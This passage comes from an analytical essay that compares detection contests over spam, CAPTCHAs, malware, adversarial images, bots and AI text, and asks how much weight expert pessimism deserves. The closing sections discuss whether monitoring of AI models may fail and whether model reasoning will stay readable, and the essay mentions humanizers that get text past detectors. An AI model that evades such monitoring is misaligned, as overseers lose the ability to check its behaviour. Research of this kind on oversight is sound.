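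Services that stayed usable could still be expensive to protect. According to Google's *Gmail* page, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If that percentage holds for spam alone, up to about 10,000 spam emails a minute still get through. Google can't count the ones that nobody notices or reports.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million worldwide. A 2002 prediction that spam would remain a costly nuisance would have been more accurate than either Graham's or Bowers's.

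### Changes of method

Many forecasters analyzed one method carefully but did not foresee the next. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, Bowers argued that only paid email or a network of people vouching for one another could replace filters. He urged readers to start building such a system immediately because he expected demand for it within a year. Gates also expected payment to succeed. Instead, providers improved their filters and checked more evidence about senders. The win-win argument for CAPTCHAs covered attacks by programs but not by hired workers, and Graham did not foresee how cheap hijacked computers would become.

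*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) suggests that the effects of a new kind of weapon are harder to forecast than the effects of having more of an existing one, because attackers and defenders discover how to use a new kind partly by trial and error. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders.

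A new method overturned a sound argument about CAPTCHAs. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) argued that spammers and virus writers have an advantage because they only have to produce new items, while the defender has the harder job of recognizing them. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, since the website produces new puzzles and the evader's program has to recognize what they show. The paper concluded that careful websites had "largely won the war" against solving software, though it allowed that a technological breakthrough could change this.

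The researchers calculated that if a solving program cost $10,000 to write, it would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand. At 30% accuracy, that would take more than 65 million attempts, and a website could change its puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

But the calculation depended on evaders needing a new program for each kind of puzzle, and by 2014 researchers had programs that could read many kinds. Since 2010, spam filters and antivirus programs have outlasted distorted-text CAPTCHAs, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about roles.

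Some forecasters foresaw a change of method. Bursztein's group expected solvers to combine two steps, IBM's researchers expected boot viruses to displace file viruses, and Graham expected spammers to start varying their wording if filters that match identical messages became a serious obstacle. Extrapolations can also fail without a new method. The 2021 forecast of robust accuracy was too high because progress paused.

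### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of harm were sometimes too low but more often too high. McAfee overestimated the Michelangelo virus by a factor of hundreds, Crootof lost her bet on deepfakes, and the more alarming warnings about the 2024 elections were wrong too. The clearest underestimate is Graham's expectation that spammers would give up.

Rutstein's estimate for Michelangelo and Lu's reassurance about cars were about right. The IBM group's forecasts, which were based on records of actual incidents, were too. But a correct forecast of low harm can stop being accurate, as happened when virus infections rose later in the 1990s.

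### Features that helped defenders

Five features might explain why some defenders did better than others:

| Case | Evader must keep something detectable | Defender sees many attempts and retrains quickly | Each attempt costs the evader real money | One mistake does little harm | Provenance can replace content | Defender's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Good |
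| CAPTCHAs | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Puzzles fell, websites stayed usable |
| Malware | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Good against malware, weaker against other intrusions |
| Adversarial examples | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Poor |
| Bots | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Unknown |
| AI content | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Good on unedited text, poor on disguised text |
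| Oversight | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unsettled |

Some of these marks are debatable. Sending spam costs too little to limit spammers much, while solving a CAPTCHA can cost more than what it protects is worth. Provenance counts as present where the defender can usually check where an email, a download or a visitor came from, and as absent for AI content because most genuine text and pictures carry no record of their origin. The marks for bots apply to outside researchers. Social networks have private data, so they might earn two more.

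The first feature fits the record best. Of the four contests with the clearest results (spam, CAPTCHAs, malware and adversarial examples), defenders did well only against spam and malware, where evaders had something they couldn't give up. A spam message has to lead its reader somewhere and a virus has to decrypt itself, but a CAPTCHA solver needs only the right answer, and an altered picture needs only to produce the wrong label. The match could be a coincidence. If each feature were equally likely to be present or absent in each contest, there would be a 28% chance that at least one of the five matched all four results. Whoever decides which features are present also knows the results already, which could bias those decisions.

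*Whetstones* (2026), a paper on malware, explains how several independent kinds of evidence help the defender. Evading a single detection rule may take one modification, but an evader who faces several independent measurements has to look normal on all of them, and each new trick may leave a trace. Bowers had warned that a message written to beat one spam filter would probably beat the others, so users could not just multiply the filters' success rates. He was right about filters that check the same words, but evidence from a message's wording and evidence from the machine that sent it are more nearly independent.

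Websites now check how visitors act, because behavior should be harder for bots to change. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared people with three commercial AI agents on 30 short tasks. The agents scored about as well as people on 13 of them. On those 13, a classifier using only the scores had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while one using details of each participant's behavior reached 0.88.

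The researchers then trained other models to imitate people on three of the tasks. The commercial agents' behavior had differed from people's by an average of 1.07 to 1.65 standard deviations. Training models on the exact measures the researchers used reduced the difference to 0.22, but it rose to 0.66 when those models faced a different task. Behavior is therefore useful evidence mainly while evaders don't know what the website measures. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which gives them an interest in the result.

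Every contest except those over adversarial examples and bots involved quick retraining, so it cannot explain why CAPTCHAs were defeated and spam filters were not. The cost of each attempt did not prevent CAPTCHAs from being defeated either, though it helped protect the websites that used them. Tolerance of mistakes is a better guide to how good a detector has to be than to who wins.

### What the proofs were worth

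Cohen's proof about viruses and the 2023 limit on detectors of AI text were both correct, but neither was a good basis for predicting how well detectors would work. Virus scanners could be useful without being perfect. The limit on text detectors is severe only if AI writing closely resembles human writing, and so far unedited text from chat models does not.

To turn either proof into a forecast, someone has to predict when its assumptions will hold, which is usually the hard part. Proofs that favor the defender, such as the one behind the CAPTCHA, also depend on their assumptions.

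The proofs were more useful for checking optimistic claims. Cohen's result justified dismissing any vendor who promised to catch every virus, and Tramèr's theorem showed that claims about roughly a dozen detectors of altered images were implausible. Laurie and Clayton's calculation about email puzzles, though not a proof, was a better forecast than most of the proofs because its assumptions were prices and sending rates that people could measure.

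### Does investment explain the record instead?

In international relations, the "offence–defence balance" is how easy attacking is compared with defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance can depend on how much both sides invest. They expect that in many conflicts, growing investment will help attackers at first and defenders later.

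One of their models concerns software with N undiscovered security flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and a defender independently finds and repairs D. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to exploit is:

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides find equally many. The attacker can expect to exploit 0.9 flaws if each side finds one and 2.5 if each finds five. The defender eventually wins because once each side has found all ten, the attacker has none left to exploit.

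Missile defence is an exception, because a ship cannot completely surround itself with interceptors. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor with a 90% chance of stopping it, on average one missile will get through in an attack of ten and ten will get through in an attack of a hundred, so growth on both sides helps the attacker.

Most detection contests resemble missile defence more than the search for flaws. Spammers can always send more messages, and a filter that catches 99% of spam lets through twice as much when the volume doubles. The growth of spam did not overwhelm inboxes, contrary to what this model predicts, because filters also became more accurate. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat such improvement as a separate kind of change.

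Their account fits better in a looser version, in which defenders do well where they spend heavily. An earlier version of the spam study, by Reiley and Rao (2012), notes that large email providers can stop spam more cheaply and that this helped concentrate email among a few companies. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) reports that a new language model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. *Whetstones* makes a similar point about malware, where one rule can protect millions of computers but attackers have to adapt to each environment.

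But spending does not explain every outcome. Google and Microsoft had plenty of money and still lost the contest over distorted-text CAPTCHAs, while Pangram succeeded at detecting unedited AI text after OpenAI, a far richer company, had withdrawn its detector. Companies may also invest most where they already expect to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that defensive investment can help only if organizations make it.

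Later researchers disagree about which side AI will help. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) expects attackers to keep an advantage because the number of possible attacks keeps growing, and describes the cycle of detection, evasion and retraining as unavoidable. Spam and malware suggest such a cycle can continue for decades while the affected services remain usable. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance unclear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI may shift it unpredictably. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side the balance favors is very useful, because "balance" can refer to spending, damage or difficulty.

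Speed may be easier to measure. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models the ratio between how fast defenders detect attacks and how fast attackers get past each layer of defence. A small change in this ratio can matter as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. This supports the case for quick retraining, but defenders can also improve the ratio by slowing attackers down. Motoyama and colleagues found that many forums did this by blocking an internet address after five to seven failed CAPTCHAs.

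## How much weight the record gives to today's pessimism

Suppose someone gives detectors a 50% chance of losing a particular contest, then learns that experts expect them to lose. How much that person should revise the estimate depends on how often experts are pessimistic about contests that detectors survive.

### What an expert's pessimism is worth

Suppose that experts voice pessimism in 80% of the contests that detectors lose and in 60% of those they survive. Their pessimism then raises a 50% estimate only to 57%:

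0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

If experts voice pessimism in only 20% of the contests that detectors survive, the same calculation gives 80%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 20% would end at 25% with the first set of figures and at 50% with the second.

These percentages are only illustrations, but the older cases give some evidence of how common false alarms are. Defenders did well against spam and malware, yet both contests had prominent pessimists, including Bowers, McAfee and Dye. That suggests a false-alarm rate nearer 60% than 20%. But Bowers was a commentator, and McAfee and Dye sold antivirus software. If only researchers count as experts, false alarms look rarer, because IBM's virus researchers were mostly calm.

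We can learn less from the cases about the 80%. In the contest over image classifiers, designers kept expecting their defences to hold while other researchers kept breaking them, and nobody polled the field to find out which view was more common. If one pessimistic expert is enough to count a contest as having had pessimistic forecasts, nearly every contest counts, and the pessimism is no evidence of how a contest will turn out.

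Several pessimists are stronger evidence than one only if they reached their views independently. With the 80% and 60% figures, ten independent pessimistic experts would raise a 50% estimate to 95%. If all ten were repeating one paper's argument, the estimate should stay close to 57%.

### How little a few cases settle

If pessimists had been right about four of five past contests, their accuracy could still be worse than a coin toss. A statistician who started with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, would get a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 96% for the pessimists' accuracy. If they had been right 40 times out of 50, the interval would be about 67% to 89%.

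The real cases provide less evidence than this calculation assumes, because they are not independent. Seven of the image defences that Athalye's group defeated had the same weakness, so they are closer to one failure than to seven. Spam filters and antivirus programs both benefited from large companies that could update protection for millions of customers at once. If every pair among five cases has a correlation of 0.5, the five provide about as much information as 1.7 independent cases (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

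Hindsight also affects which cases anyone studies. People rarely call a contest an arms race until both sides have kept it going for a while. If a detector failed in its first month and its owners gave up, probably nobody wrote its history, so the familiar cases probably include too many defenders who held on. But a defence that discouraged evaders from even trying would also leave few traces. A fairer method would be to list the forecasts in every detection paper from one year's conferences before looking up any outcomes.

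### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can lead people to build the defence that proves it wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton listed such self-defeating predictions among five sources of unintended consequences, according to Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*.

Suppose a researcher warns that a filter has an 80% chance of failing unless its makers change it. The makers change it, and the chance falls to 20%. If this happened with five filters, about four would survive, and the researcher would appear to have been wrong about those four even though every warning was sound.

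Any pessimist whose forecast failed can say that defenders prevented the outcome by heeding the warning, so this claim needs evidence. It doesn't excuse the forecasts about the Michelangelo virus, because the virus was rare to begin with, or Bowers's forecast, which had already allowed for retraining. It might excuse a forecaster who said what would happen if defenders did nothing, provided there is evidence that they acted on the warning.

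Publishing an optimistic prediction can also help make it wrong. Asirra's designers gave other researchers an obvious target when they published their 1 in 54,000 estimate. Designers of image defences invited attacks in the same way, which probably makes their record look worse than that of companies that published no figures.

### How well experts have forecast AI

Since there are so few detection contests, experts' record of predicting AI progress more generally is also useful. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do 32 things, such as fold laundry or write a good high school essay. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, graded the estimates in February 2023. By its count, the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the milestones by then, and it had reached ten.

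The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long. Their score is respectable, but anyone who knew that ten of the 32 would happen and gave each a 31% chance would have scored the same. They seem to have judged the overall pace better than the order.

Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions in summer 2022 and did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though it had reached that level in 2019.

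Alexander suspects that people asked such questions pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. Six or seven years happened to be about right in 2016. A reviewer who had seen only the first survey would have trusted the experts far too much.

Results from forecasting tournaments are more mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had no overall bias toward predicting fast or slow progress, but they underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the forecasts beat the weak baseline of spreading probability evenly over the possible range.

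In the 2022 tournament that included the question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists gave the results AI achieved on four tests an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Specialists predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the forecasters were not cautious about all technology.

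The respondents to Epoch AI's survey for 2025 were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Yet OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which the respondents had given only a 30% chance of happening.

More recent errors have been larger. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution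 to one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the experts' median forecast had been a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

Experts were still underestimating the pace of AI progress in spring 2026. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The survey opened on 20 April, and according to Todd, AI reached three hours that month. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

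| Forecasts | Forecasters | Questions scored | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 352 AI researchers | 32 milestones | Little overall bias |
| 2022 repeat | About 740 AI researchers | The same 32 | Nine milestones came early, none late |
| Metaculus tournament | 25 to 100 people per question | 69 of 111 | Test scores too low, computing power and paper counts too high |
| 2022 tournament | 169 specialists and superforecasters | 38 of 172, on several subjects | AI too slow, climate technology too fast |
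| Epoch AI's survey for 2025 | 421 volunteers | 10 of 11 | Hacking skill and revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Todd's review | Researchers, superforecasters, the public and company leaders | No fixed list | Mostly too slow, except company leaders |

Forecasters can also learn from such errors. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, notes that Steinhardt, who had commissioned the 2021 forecasts, made his own for 2023 after seeing how far off the earlier ones were. The actual results fell near the middle of his ranges. Some experts may therefore have already corrected for their past caution, so a standard adjustment for it could be unnecessary in their case.

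### What faster progress means for detection

If experts underestimate AI, they underestimate what both sides of a detection contest will be able to do. Suppose better models let spammers triple the share of their messages that get past a filter, but also let the filter's makers cut that share to a third. The share stays the same. An expert who expected spammers only to double the share and the filter's makers only to halve it would have underestimated AI but still predicted the share correctly.

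When a defence depends on something machines cannot do, AI progress helps the attacker more than the defender. Better machine vision helps a program solve a picture puzzle but does little for the website that sets it. Forecasts that a CAPTCHA will last therefore deserve less trust if experts tend to underestimate AI. Detecting AI-written text depends on whether new models write more like people, and Nakajima and Mizuno found no steady trend in that direction. AI research has also sometimes fallen short of expectations. The robustness of image classifiers, for example, was below its 2021 forecast.

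Faster progress may change the date of an outcome more than the outcome itself. A forecaster who expected an evasion method in 2030 and a defence against it in 2031 might see both in 2027.

### The case for giving pessimists more weight

Older contests may be a poor guide to current ones because evaders had to pay for work that AI now does cheaply. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft research report, tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year. It uses the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally give an attacker access to somebody's bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

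*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost barely depends on the number of victims from attacks that require effort for each victim. The first kind reaches vastly more people. AI could move many attacks from the second kind to the first.

Suppose that knowing people's dogs' names lets an attacker into one account in 10,000, and that each account yields $500. Targeting a million people would then bring in $50,000. If a person had to spend $5 worth of time on each target, the search would cost $5 million. Czybik and colleagues' AI system researched and wrote to each person for about 3 cents, and at that price the search would cost $30,000. The attack would become profitable, and its earlier absence would have given defenders no reason to expect it. AI-generated content and AI oversight also lack some of the features that helped defenders against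 spam.

Defenders can use cheap labor too, by having a model examine every message and every login. Attackers also still need a way to collect the money, which was the weak point of the pill sellers whom Levchenko and colleagues studied. In Barracuda's sample, AI was still uncommon in business fraud, where personal details are especially valuable. Falling costs are a good reason to expect more personalized attacks. Predicting how many will succeed is a separate task, and the older cases can still help with it.

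### The case for giving them less

Pessimism about security tends to accumulate whether or not it is justified. According to Herley, this is because defenders who wrongly assume an attack is impossible learn of their mistake when it first succeeds, but those who wrongly assume an attack is possible may never find out. New evidence can therefore justify adding a warning but hardly ever removing one.

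A field that works like this will produce many false alarms, which make its pessimism weak evidence. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016), a set of slides, quotes a ten-year prediction that the cryptographer Adi Shamir made in 2002, that security outside cryptography "will remain a mess". The prediction had a date, but nobody could say what outcome would have proved it wrong.

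Herley's slides also show what can happen when people accept every warning. A person with 100 accounts who followed the familiar advice to choose random passwords and never reuse them would have to memorize the equivalent of 1,361 digits of pi.

But a claim that nobody can refute may still be true, and some pessimists have made claims that others could check. The researchers who broke image defences did so, as did Karr and colleagues when they tested a humanizer. Herley's argument is a reason to discount any forecast that lacks a measure or a deadline, but not a pessimistic forecast that has both.

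### Pessimism about AI-generated content

Some claims about AI-written text have been tested directly, which makes expert opinion on them almost irrelevant. For example, tests such as Karr and colleagues' measure whether a humanizer can get text past Pangram, and the record of spam forecasts adds nothing to their results.

The prediction that even unedited text will become undetectable is different, because it is about models that don't exist yet. In 2019 OpenAI expected detection to get harder, and in 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that it would, but this has not happened so far. Experts have been pessimistic for years while detectors improved, so another such forecast should raise the estimated probability only slightly, for example from 50% to about 57%. It would be much better evidence if several independently tested detectors missed a new model's unedited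 text.

It also matters whether AI content is supposed to fool people or software. The 2,778 researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. If that means listeners can't tell the difference, the forecast could come true even while software can still identify the song as AI-generated.

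Forecasts that magazines or schools will be unable to cope should start from a lower probability, because Bowers and Dye were both wrong about services that had other ways to adapt. A starting probability of 20% rises to 25% under the weaker set of figures. The argument for giving pessimism more weight applies mostly to fraud with cloned voices or personal messages, where AI has cut the cost per victim. It applies less to student essays, because a student never had to produce them in bulk.

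### Pessimism about oversight

Some pessimists about oversight, such as Pachocki, work for companies with a commercial reason to play the problem down, so they probably raise fewer false alarms. If they voiced pessimism in 80% of the cases where monitoring failed and 30% of the cases where it worked, hearing their pessimism would raise a 50% estimate of the chance of failure to 73%. But a company may also gain from describing its models as powerful, and safety researchers' work seems more important if the problem is hard.

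Past accuracy helps little in judging claims about superintelligence, such as Nanda's doubt that current approaches will provide highly reliable safeguards. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions that have already resolved had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so their scores are no guide to whose fears were better founded. Experts' long-range answers also depend heavily on wording. Alexander reports that researchers in the 2016 survey put human-level AI at 2061 when asked about all tasks and at 2138 when asked about all occupations.

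Warnings about oversight are also unusually likely to prevent what they predict, because the people who hear them design the systems. If models' written reasoning is still readable in 2030, that might be because some developers heeded Korbak and colleagues' warning about training it. Evaluators could check this by comparing those developers' models with models from developers who ignored the warning.

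A developer can also act on a warning without believing that it will probably come true. If a monitor costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%, so the decision is the same at 57% as at 80%. A school deciding whether to punish a student over a detector's result can't tolerate that much uncertainty, because a mistake in either direction harms someone.
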